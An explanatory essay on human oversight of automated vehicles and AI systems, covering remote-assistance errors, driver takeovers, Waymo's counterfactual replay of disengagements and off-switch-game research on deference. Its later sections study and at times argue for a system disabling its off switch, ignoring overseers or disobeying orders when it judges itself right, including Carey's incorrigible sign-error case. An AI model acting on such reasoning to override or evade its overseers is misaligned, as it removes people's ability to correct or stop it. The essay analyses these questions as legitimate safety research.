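Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS advice whether a contrary instruction comes before, during or after it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to the advice. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ranked TCAS advice above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. In its procedures,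 ICAO now also tells pilots to follow the advice when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

The rule sets in advance whose plan everyone will follow. The people involved had only 36 seconds, which was too little time to settle this themselves. The same problem can also occur outside aviation. An engineer who halts a software agent while it is copying a database could lose the data if a second agent keeps deleting the original.

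### A wrong answer about a school bus

An overseer can intervene with a single word. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

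There was no crash, and the NTSB doesn't report that a child was about to cross, but the car had correctly stayed stopped until the agent gave it a false answer. Unlike most misses, which let a system continue when it should stop, this one set a stationary car in motion. It also fits the definition of an intervention, because the agent's answer replaced what the car was doing.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered as they did. Four other vehicles passed the bus after the car stopped and before the agent replied, and an agent who saw them could have taken them as a sign that the bus was not signalling. That is speculation, but such a cue would mislead someone looking at a poor or partial picture.

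The false "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a false "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey in which Waymo said that its remote staff give recommendations that the driving system can accept or reject. That safeguard is weakest when the system sends staff a question it can't resolve itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting their answer.

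Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before the Austin incident. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a report of one such case in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December, a month before the Austin car passed the bus, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Regulators were still investigating whether the update had worked in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). One documented answer from remote staff is not enough evidence to blame them for the whole series of incidents.

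### Driving from a distance

Tesla goes further than Waymo and lets remote operators drive its robotaxis. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes Tesla's reports to the regulator on two crashes in Austin. In July 2025 a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took control, accelerated and drove it "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence". In January 2026 another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

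Tesla redacted the narrative in every crash report it filed until the spring of 2026, so the public has only recently been able to read such accounts, according to Electrek (2026). By the autumn, Electrek had counted five collisions under remote control, UA.News reports. In the two latest, both in August, cars touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph and a dumpster at 1 mph.

In the July 2025 case, the car wasn't moving on its own, and it crashed only because a remote operator moved it. The operator may have misjudged a hazard, but a delayed video feed or clumsy controls could equally have caused the crash, and the published accounts don't describe what the operator could see. A crash rate can't be calculated from the five collisions because Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over.

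Waymo told Senator Markey that its staff had not driven its cars remotely. It said the one exception was a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, which nobody had used outside training. Preventing remote staff from steering avoids crashes like Tesla's, but the Austin car still passed the bus because of what a remote agent told it.

### The first seconds of manual control

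A driver inside the car has a better view than a remote operator, but she too may be unready when she takes over. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, put 32 people in a driving simulator whose automation repeatedly switched itself off. In the more urgent version, the car in front braked as hard as it could just as the automation switched off, and reaction times ranged from 0 to 3.3 seconds. At 15 m/s, a driver who takes 3.3 seconds to react travels almost 50 m before she brakes.

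The experimenters also tried a gentler handover, in which the automation kept half the control. In the urgent version, this raised the lowest time to collision (TTC) by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers, although several crashed with it. In these tests the automation triggered the handover, so the drivers had made no judgement about danger. An overseer who chooses when to take over is probably better prepared, but if she acts on a false alarm, she also gives up automation that was working.

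The best evidence from real roads is *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after disengagement, the switch from automated to manual driving. Many takeovers had nothing to do with danger, so reviewers removed those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light, leaving 6,206.

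In 2,031 of these disengagements, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of those cases, the lowest time to collision (TTC) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. It typically took about 2.1 seconds for the TTC to recover to its earlier level or for the gap to stop shrinking, but in roughly a quarter of cases it took more than five seconds.

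It is tempting to conclude that the drivers made things worse, but the figures don't show that, because TTC can go on falling while a driver brakes quite hard enough. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, Wang and Zhou give the rate of change of TTC as

−1 + sb ÷ c².

So TTC starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. In the 45 m example, the car starts to brake with a gap of 31.5 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, so it would have to brake at more than 7.1 m/s² for TTC to rise at once. It brakes at 4 m/s², so TTC keeps falling at first, although the stop is under control. If that stop had followed a takeover, it would count towards the 78.5%.

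Drivers also tend to take over when a situation is getting worse, and it may briefly keep getting worse whoever is in control. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the data can't show how any of these conflicts would have developed if the automation had stayed on. Some drivers may well have been right to act. Among 749 of the more critical events, reviewers found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the logged data on the vehicle ahead were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. The driver could have seen something the system had not, but the recordings can't show whether the fault lay in a sensor, the tracking software or elsewhere.

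Crash records can be misread in the same way. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studied 168 crashes in California in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or a disengagement shortly before it. A disengagement occurred in 24% of the crashes, and the collision was the next event after 68% of those disengagements. This sequence appears whether the test driver saw a crash coming and grabbed the wheel too late or caused the crash by grabbing it. Crash records also leave out the takeovers that ended safely, which are the great majority.

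The ADAS-TO data say more about what prompts a takeover. Wang and Zhou measured looming as closing speed divided by gap, which is 1 ÷ TTC. They then fitted a rule for how hard people brake once they are driving themselves:

braking = 3.21 × (speed)^0.74 × (gap)^−0.22 × looming,

in metres and seconds, with a delay of about a third of a second. They used this rule to work out how a typical driver would have handled the last second before each takeover, and called any looming beyond that level "excess looming". Each extra 0.01 per second of it raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, after allowing for the looming itself, the car's speed and other factors. In other words, drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a person would have let it.

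Excess looming improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly. It raised a standard score for distinguishing moments just before a takeover from other moments. The score rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and Zhou caution that their rule describes average behaviour and can't be used to infer what a particular driver expected.

Still, the finding fits the case where a safe stop looks like a crash. If the rule holds for a stationary obstacle, it gives about 3.4 m/s² of braking at the start of the 45 m example, while the car won't brake for another 0.9 seconds. A supervisor who compares the car with her own driving would think it was braking late whether or not it had detected the obstacle, so excess looming can't separate false alarms from needed interventions.

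## How often are interventions unnecessary, and how can anyone tell?

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to estimate what a car would have done if its test driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for the disengagements in a year of testing with a trained operator behind the wheel around Phoenix, Arizona.

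### Replaying a disengagement

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers start the driving software from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, and feed it the recorded sensor data. They use the version that was on the car that day, because a later version may have benefited from lessons learned from the same event.
2. The software drives a simulated car for a few seconds. The engineers check whether this car ever overlaps with another road user, assuming that everyone else moves exactly as they did in reality.
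3. If there is an overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other road user's recorded movements. The simulated person reacts when events depart from what they expected, after a delay, and can't brake or swerve harder than people can.
4. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate how bad the impact would have been from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the third step with a hypothetical case. A car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and resumes the original speed, and the vehicle behind never has to slow down. In the replay, the car slows down, but the recorded vehicle behind continues at full speed and hits it.

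Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s with 15 m between them, and the car would have slowed at 2 m/s² to 5 m/s. In the second step, the vehicles overlap after 3.9 seconds. In the third step, a simulated driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stays at least 11.6 m away, so there is no collision.

The operator in this example took over because she thought the car was being too cautious, not because she was afraid. Her disengagement still falls into the same category as a frightened driver's needless stop, because neither car would have been in a collision if its driver had not intervened.

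### More than 99.9%, and 62%

The data cover 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. Schwall and colleagues count 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation.

Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety, so we can't count every unneeded disengagement as a false alarm about danger. They don't publish the total number of disengagements or the number made for safety, but we can work out a minimum for the total. The simulations found 27 cases in which there would have been contact if the operator hadn't disengaged. If those were less than 0.1% of the total, the operators disengaged more than 27,000 times. The published figures are consistent with very different rates of false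 alarms. If 1% of 27,000 disengagements were for safety, 27 out of 270, or 10%, were needed to prevent a contact. If only 0.2% were for safety, half of them were needed.

Even with a complete list of safety disengagements, we could calculate only what share of *interventions* were unnecessary. To calculate the false-alarm rate, we would also need to count the safe situations in which the overseer did not intervene.

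The same data can make operators look indispensable, since operators appear to have prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. Dividing the 29 simulated contacts by the total of 47 gives 62%, which is slightly too high. Two of the 29 were not prevented, because the car did touch something after the operator took over, and Waymo counted the worse outcome that the simulation predicted without the takeover. The total of 47 also includes one actual contact in a car with no operator.

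"Crash" is also a strong word for some of these events. Waymo expected no injury from 30 of the 47, and the 47 include a pedestrian or cyclist bumping into the side of a stationary car. But the simulated contacts were worse on average than the actual ones. Waymo put the chance of an injury at 10% or more in 13 of the 29 simulated contacts and 4 of the 18 actual ones.

Both readings can be true because they are proportions of different totals. Fewer than one disengagement in a thousand prevented a contact, but those few prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. A manager who saw only the first figure might tell operators to intervene less, and would risk losing some of the 27 disengagements that prevented a contact.

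### Google's 69 takeovers

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, published data that help estimate how often interventions are unnecessary. Its disengagement report to California for September 2014 to November 2015 covers about 424,000 miles. The report separates 272 disengagements in which the car detected a failure of its own technology from 69 in which the test driver took over for safety. Google replayed the 69 in its simulator and found that 13 (19%) would have ended in contact without the takeover, two of them with traffic cones. The other 56 takeovers, about four in five, didn't prevent a contact.

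The true share of false alarms could be higher or lower than four in five, because Google chose which takeovers to report. Its drivers switched the automation off many thousands of times, and Google left out the cases it considered routine. It included the 56 takeovers that led to no contact in simulation because they had revealed behaviour that could cause a contact elsewhere, such as misreading a traffic light. A driver who stopped the car from running a red light at an empty junction would be among the 56, but she would hardly have misjudged the danger. A driver who braked for a queue that the car was about to stop for might not be on the list.

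Newer figures of this kind are hard to find. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) lists what companies had to enter in California's later reports. The list includes who started each disengagement, where it happened and why, but not what would have happened without the disengagement.

Roughly 13% of Waymo's reported disengagements in California may have prevented a contact. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, by Brad Templeton, who once worked with Google's car team, puts the company's rate there at about one reported disengagement per 30,000 miles. In Phoenix, operators prevented one contact per 226,000 miles, according to simulations. The estimate assumes that the two places were equally demanding. Suburban Phoenix is probably easier to drive in, so the true share in California may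 have been higher.

### How far to trust the replay

Waymo wrote the driving software, the simulator and the models of human behaviour, and the models are proprietary. It also had a stake in the results, since one stated aim of the publication was to increase public confidence in automated vehicles. These are reasons to want an outside check, but not every assumption favoured the company. In one event, late at night, a car approached the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. The result was a head-on collision at 29 mph, one of the five simulated contacts severe enough to set off an airbag. If the engineers had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might not have produced a collision.

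The models also simulate only one response to each situation. In the pedestrian example, a following driver who brakes at 6 m/s² hits the car only if he takes more than about 3.2 seconds to react, so a model with a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds will never show a collision. If one driver in 200 takes longer than 3.2 seconds because he is looking at a phone, a thousand such cases would produce about five collisions. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that errors can go both ways, and suggest assigning probabilities to outcomes as a possible improvement.

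Another limitation is that the order of the steps biases the results towards calling interventions unnecessary. The engineers model other people's reactions only if the recorded movements produce an overlap, so this step can remove contacts but can't add any. For example, a driver might start to pull out of a side road, see the operator swerve, and stop. In the replay he stops as well, although the simulated car never swerves. The engineers find no overlap and count the operator's swerve among the disengagements that prevented nothing, even though the other driver might have kept going if the operator hadn't swerved.

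A test with a short time horizon can also miss hazards. A car that halts on a railway line will pass a test that lasts a few seconds, unless the train is already close. Schwall and colleagues also leave out second impacts, such as those that can follow when a collision pushes a car into another lane. They defend this with police data, in which 99% of vehicle-to-vehicle collisions in similar driving conditions had either no later impact or one no worse than the first.

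The hardest hazards to check are those the car didn't detect. The replay uses the car's own sensor recordings, so it can't produce a collision with an object missing from them. If the sensors missed a cable hanging across the road and the operator saw it, she was right to stop, but the simulation would show the car driving on unharmed. Such gaps seem to matter, since the logged data on the vehicle ahead were often missing or wrong in the critical ADAS-TO takeovers that reviewers examined.

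Driving without an operator tests the predictions directly. At the rate of actual and simulated contacts in the operator miles, 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact. They produced one. Even if the simulations were exactly right, there was roughly a 40% chance of at least one contact, so this is too little data to tell us much. Much more data is now available. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. These crashes were observed, not simulated, and the institute is independent of Waymo. But the cars run much newer software, so their record can't show whether an operator needed to grab the wheel in 2019.

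### Disengagement rates as a measure of safety

From 2014, California required companies to report their disengagements on public roads every year. The reports became an informal ranking in which cars that went further between disengagements looked safer. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* called the 2016 disengagements "failures", although some happened when the driver only suspected a problem. Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, said its cars averaged 28,520 miles per "reportable" disengagement in 2020, according to The Robot Report.

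The number of interventions depends on the overseer's criterion as well as on the car. Over 10,000 situations, the overseer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 3.3, would produce different counts under a strict criterion and a lenient one.

| | Hazards | Needed interventions | False alarms | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overseer | 50 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Lenient overseer, same car | 50 | 48 | 475 | 523 |
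| Lenient overseer, car with half the hazards | 25 | 24 | 476 | 500 |

The first two rows describe the same car, but it looks almost sixteen times worse under the lenient overseer. In the third row the car is twice as safe, but the disengagement count falls by only 4%. Anyone choosing among the three by disengagements would pick the first, where 23 hazards went unchecked.

Khan and colleagues found that test drivers started 89% of the 8,216 disengagements reported for 2022 and 84% of the 6,562 reported for 2023. Many of these drivers were acting out of caution, because their employers had told them to take over if they had any doubt. Each company also decided which takeovers to report. Apple filed about 73% of the 2022 reports, which could mean that its cars performed poorly, that its drivers were cautious, or that it reported events that other companies left out.

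A company's own rate could also change suddenly. Apple's average rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year, according to Claims Journal (2020), while the company greatly reduced its test mileage. Better software may explain some of the improvement, but easier routes or a new rule about what to report could also explain it.

Waymo dealt with the problem by leaving out disengagements when its simulations indicated that nothing bad would have happened without the driver's intervention. Templeton thinks this is probably the right approach, because a government report shouldn't make drivers afraid to take over. It removes many false alarms from the count, but the resulting rate depends on Waymo's simulator, which has the weaknesses described above, and can't be compared with the rate of a company that reports every disengagement. In 2020 Waymo itself said the metric "does not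 provide relevant insights", according to Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports*.

The written explanations don't help much to identify false alarms. Companies filed 14,778 reports in 2022 and 2023 but used only 542 distinct descriptions, many of them stock phrases. Khan and colleagues sorted these by cause and found only two in which the driver was at fault, both times for switching the automation off by accident. Their scheme has six categories for the car's own functions and one for outside factors such as other drivers, but none for a test driver who wrongly thought there was danger. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* similarly attributes about 75% of disengagements to system-related causes, although drivers who felt uneasy or were being careful started more than 80% of all disengagements. Identifying a real error doesn't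 show that the takeover was needed, because a car can place a parked van half a metre too far to the left without being about to hit anything.

California has now abandoned disengagement reports as a measure. The California DMV announced plans to replace them when it released the reports for the year to November 2025 (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026), and the state adopted the new rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and contrasts them with data that reflect actual performance instead of operational decisions or conservative practice.

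Companies must now report takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automation from driving reliably. This should exclude a needless takeover to stop for a queue. It may also exclude necessary takeovers in which the software was working normally but misjudged what a cyclist would do. Khan and colleagues found that faulty prediction was the most common category of cause in the old reports, at about 24%, so the new reports could omit many necessary takeovers. Much will depend on how companies interpret "degradation".

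Another new measure is hard braking. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says this covers braking while the car is driving itself, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The car must slow by at least 3 m/s, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for half a second or more. An overseer's panicked stop doesn't count, since she has switched the automation off. But when she chooses to intervene still affects the total, because taking over early prevents the car from braking hard by itself, so two identical cars could again have different records if one has a more nervous test driver.

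### The hazards that overseers miss

Counterfactual simulation of disengagements can't find misses, because it starts from the moment the overseer intervened. Misses have to be found in other records, most obviously those of crashes.

In 14 of Waymo's 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, usually while the Waymo car was stopped or slowing down. An operator can do little about that, so these contacts don't look like misses. In the other four, a driver ran a red light, a driver changed lanes into the Waymo car, a vehicle reversed into it, and a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into it while it was stationary. If we count all four as misses and the 27 prevented contacts as hits, the operators caught 27 of 31 hazards, or 87%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%, even before allowing for errors in the simulation.

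That estimate wouldn't apply to most other overseers. Waymo selected operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn that these operators' performance doesn't predict that of ordinary drivers, who are also busy driving. The owner of a partly automated car, without such training or monitoring, may miss far more.

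An overseer can also overlook a danger that somebody else averts. If the car drifts over the centre line while she is looking down and an oncoming driver swerves out of the way, there is no contact and no disengagement. By the strict definition this was not a hazard, since no harm followed, but the next oncoming driver may not react in time. California's police notices could record some of these events. Since January 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, whether or not a test driver noticed anything wrong. The notices cover only violations that an officer sees.

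## Should a system defer to an overseer who may be wrong?

The driver at the queue could stop her car needlessly only because its engineers had built it to obey the brake pedal. If they had built it to ignore the pedal whenever it estimated that the danger was low, it would have stopped gently a few metres short. Deference means letting the overseer's decision stand. Overseers often intervene when there is no hazard, which is a reason to limit deference. But any limit relies on the system's judgement, which can also be wrong.

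### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U can be positive or negative. The robot doesn't know U and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. It has three moves:

- It can act at once, which yields U. This bypasses the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
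- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. She then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, so it gains nothing from staying on for its own sake. It should wait only if waiting is better for her. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

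Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational overseer who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks both cases are possible. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, because a rational overseer will overrule it only in the other 1% of cases.

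The result depends on the overseer's decisions being related to U. If she pressed the off switch with some fixed probability regardless of U, waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a bad overseer with a toddler travelling alone to preschool in an autonomous car. It is clear what the car should do, but the toddler can't tell whether the car is doing it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also prove that a robot that is certain of an action's utility to the human should defer only if the human is perfectly rational, because a human who errs can only make the outcome worse.

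### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Acting at once yields 0.45 on average. A perfect overseer raises this to 0.95, so Δ is 0.5. An imperfect one stops a fraction f of the good actions (her false-alarm rate) and allows a fraction m of the bad ones (her miss rate). Waiting then yields 0.95(1 − f) − 0.5m, and

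Δ = 0.5 − 0.95f − 0.5m.

If the overseer misses a tenth of the bad actions, deference is worthwhile until f, the share of good actions she stops, reaches about 0.47. At that point, ten out of every eleven interventions are unnecessary, but deference still breaks even because a needed intervention saves 10, while a false alarm loses the 1 that the action would have earned.

This assumes that a needless stop does no harm beyond the lost benefit, which isn't true of hard braking in front of another car. If each unneeded intervention also does 2 units of harm, the total loss from a false alarm is 3, and deferring is better only until f reaches about 0.16. Here is the incentive to defer to four different overseers.

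| Overseer | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Δ | Δ if needless stops cost 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good | 2% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Nervous | 30% | 2% | 0.21 | −0.37 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | −0.23 | −1.18 |

A nervous overseer misses fewer hazards than a good one. Deferring to her is worthwhile as long as stopping is harmless, but the system does better without her when stopping is dangerous.

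The case for deference also weakens as the system improves. Suppose that new software cuts the share of bad actions from 5% to 0.5%, and that a needless stop is still 2 units worse than letting the action proceed. The good overseer is as accurate as before, but Δ falls from 0.39 to −0.015 because the hazards she catches are now too rare to outweigh her false alarms. On these figures, the improved system should stop deferring to her if the 0.5% figure is correct.

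### Errors that become rare as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed an overseer who makes mistakes. They modelled her as "noisily rational", which means that she allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone the overseer is. When β is close to 0 she is rational, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. If β is 1, she wrongly stops an action worth +1 about 27% of the time, but one worth +10 only about once in 22,000 times. She allows an action worth −10 just as rarely. In the worked case above, this gives a Δ of 0.24, so the robot should defer to her.

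The model describes someone who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That may fit a person choosing between two similar routes, but not one who wrongly believes that a crash is imminent. Suppose that a lorry is following so closely that a hard stop would cause a collision, and that the road ahead is clear. Carrying on is worth 10 more than stopping, but the overseer thinks she sees an obstacle and believes that carrying on is worth 10 *less*. Under the model, she will stop about once in 22,000 times. If her choice instead follows her belief, she will stop all but about once in 22,000 times.

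The overseer is confident in her mistaken belief, and the high stakes make her more likely to act on it. Asking her again wouldn't help much. If her mistakes were random, the chance that she would wrongly stop the +1 action twice in a row would be 7%, but it stays at 27% because she will give the same answer until something changes her mind.

A system that relied on this model would be too deferential in emergencies. Suppose the system puts the chance of a hazard at 1%, and carrying on is worth −10 if there is a hazard and +10 if there isn't. The overseer then brakes. Under the model, overseers almost never err at such stakes, so the system's estimate should jump to 99.6%. If she actually has a false-alarm rate of 2% and catches 90% of hazards, the correct estimate is 31%. That may still justify stopping, but not when stopping is itself likely to cause a crash.

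Another of their results doesn't depend on this particular model of error. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the expected loss if she overruled it at random. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value U is slightly higher, so the term containing π′(U) is the value of her judgement. That term grows with the robot's uncertainty and is zero if her decisions don't depend on U.

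For the first 0.9 seconds of the approach to the queue, a working car and a failed one look the same to her, so her decisions can't depend on whether the car will stop. If she brakes in a fraction f of such approaches, she catches a fraction f of the failures and also stops a fraction f of the working cars. With the values in the worked case, Δ is −0.45f, so the car should apparently ignore her until it has started to brake and she can see the difference.

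### When each side sees something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game gives the overseer all the information the robot has, whereas the driver can't see her car's plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases in which the human and the system each see only part of the situation. The human is still perfectly rational, so any false alarm comes from missing information.

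A player's observations are redundant if they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the other player's observations already reveal. If the system's observations are redundant, it can always defer without loss, even when the human doesn't know everything. If the human's are redundant, the system never needs to defer. A safety driver and her car usually each have some information the other lacks. The car has information about its braking plan, and she may notice a cable across the road that its sensors have missed.

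Garber and colleagues illustrate the middle ground with an assistant that helps a user delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of computer and code version are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it has these payoffs.

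| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The average payoff is 1. On version 1.0 she blocks legacy code that would have worked, a false alarm that occurs even though she reasons perfectly.

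The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and to ask the user only about modern code, where a mistake could crash the computer. The user answers as before. The payoffs in the four cases are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4.

A variant of the game shows that an overseer with better information does not always deserve more deference. The variant has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

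| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user can see only the first digit of the version number, which is 1 or 2. The best policy is for the assistant always to ask and for her to agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the best policy is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to ask about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3 because she can now block the disastrous combination of code B and version 1.0 without blocking anything else. This requires the assistant to ask only about code B. If it still always asked, the average would be 7/6.

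In both games, the assistant could do better still by sharing its observations with the user. In the first game, if it showed her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system able to pass on its entire observation can always defer without loss. But they construct other games in which a limited channel makes the system defer less, so adding a few warning lights to a dashboard wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case for deference.

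These are constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice. They also assume that asking for human feedback carries no penalty, and note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game require this assumption. If each question lowers the robot's utility by k, the incentive to consult even a perfect overseer in the worked case falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − k. When only 0.5% of actions are bad, the incentive is 0.05 − k, so the robot should stop asking once k exceeds a twentieth of the value of a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

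### When the system is the one that is wrong

All these calculations use the system's own estimate of the danger. A car that had failed to detect the queue would also estimate that the danger was low and calculate that it should ignore its driver for the first 0.9 seconds. Making her control depend on the car's confidence would therefore leave her unable to stop it when it was confidently wrong and only she could prevent the crash.

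The improved system estimates that 0.5% of its actions are bad. If it is right, deferring to the good overseer loses 0.015 per action. If the true share is still 5%, refusing to defer loses 0.39 per action. Deferring is therefore the better policy if there is more than a 3.6% chance that the true share is still 5%. A system that properly allowed for its own errors would defer, but the error may be in the part of the system that does this calculation.

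*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a programming error in the off-switch game, a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a system learns what a human values from what she does. The system in this example chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. The human knows which case applies and gives orders accordingly. One system in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it read the −50 as +54.

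In 5% of cases, the system has the sign error and the risky action is harmful. The system takes that action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. These cases cause an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the system could ever gain in the others, so people would be better off without the system. Uncertainty about what the human wants doesn't help, because the sign error makes the risky action look better either way.

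Carey then added a hard-coded rule that shuts the system down whenever the human tells it to. The human can now order the safe action, followed by a shutdown. This yields 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the faulty system can bypass the point at which the human can stop it. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if there are large errors elsewhere. Carey also argues that the system should have no incentive to remove or evade this module.

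*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is more favourable to disobedience. In the paper's setup, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers from them how much she cares about each of several features of an action, such as speed or distance from other cars. It then does what it estimates is best for her, even if she ordered something else. If the robot's model is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and always obeying is optimal only if she is rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

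These results change if the robot's model leaves out something the overseer cares about. A car that doesn't take horses into account may treat an order to slow down beside a rider as human error. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still outperformed blind obedience. Because leaving features out was the worse mistake, Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a more complex model and, for now, towards obedience.

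They also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one using its own method. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this recovered much of what robots with missing features had lost. Carey objects that the test can't detect every error. If a faulty system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, it will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, then choose the bad action every time.

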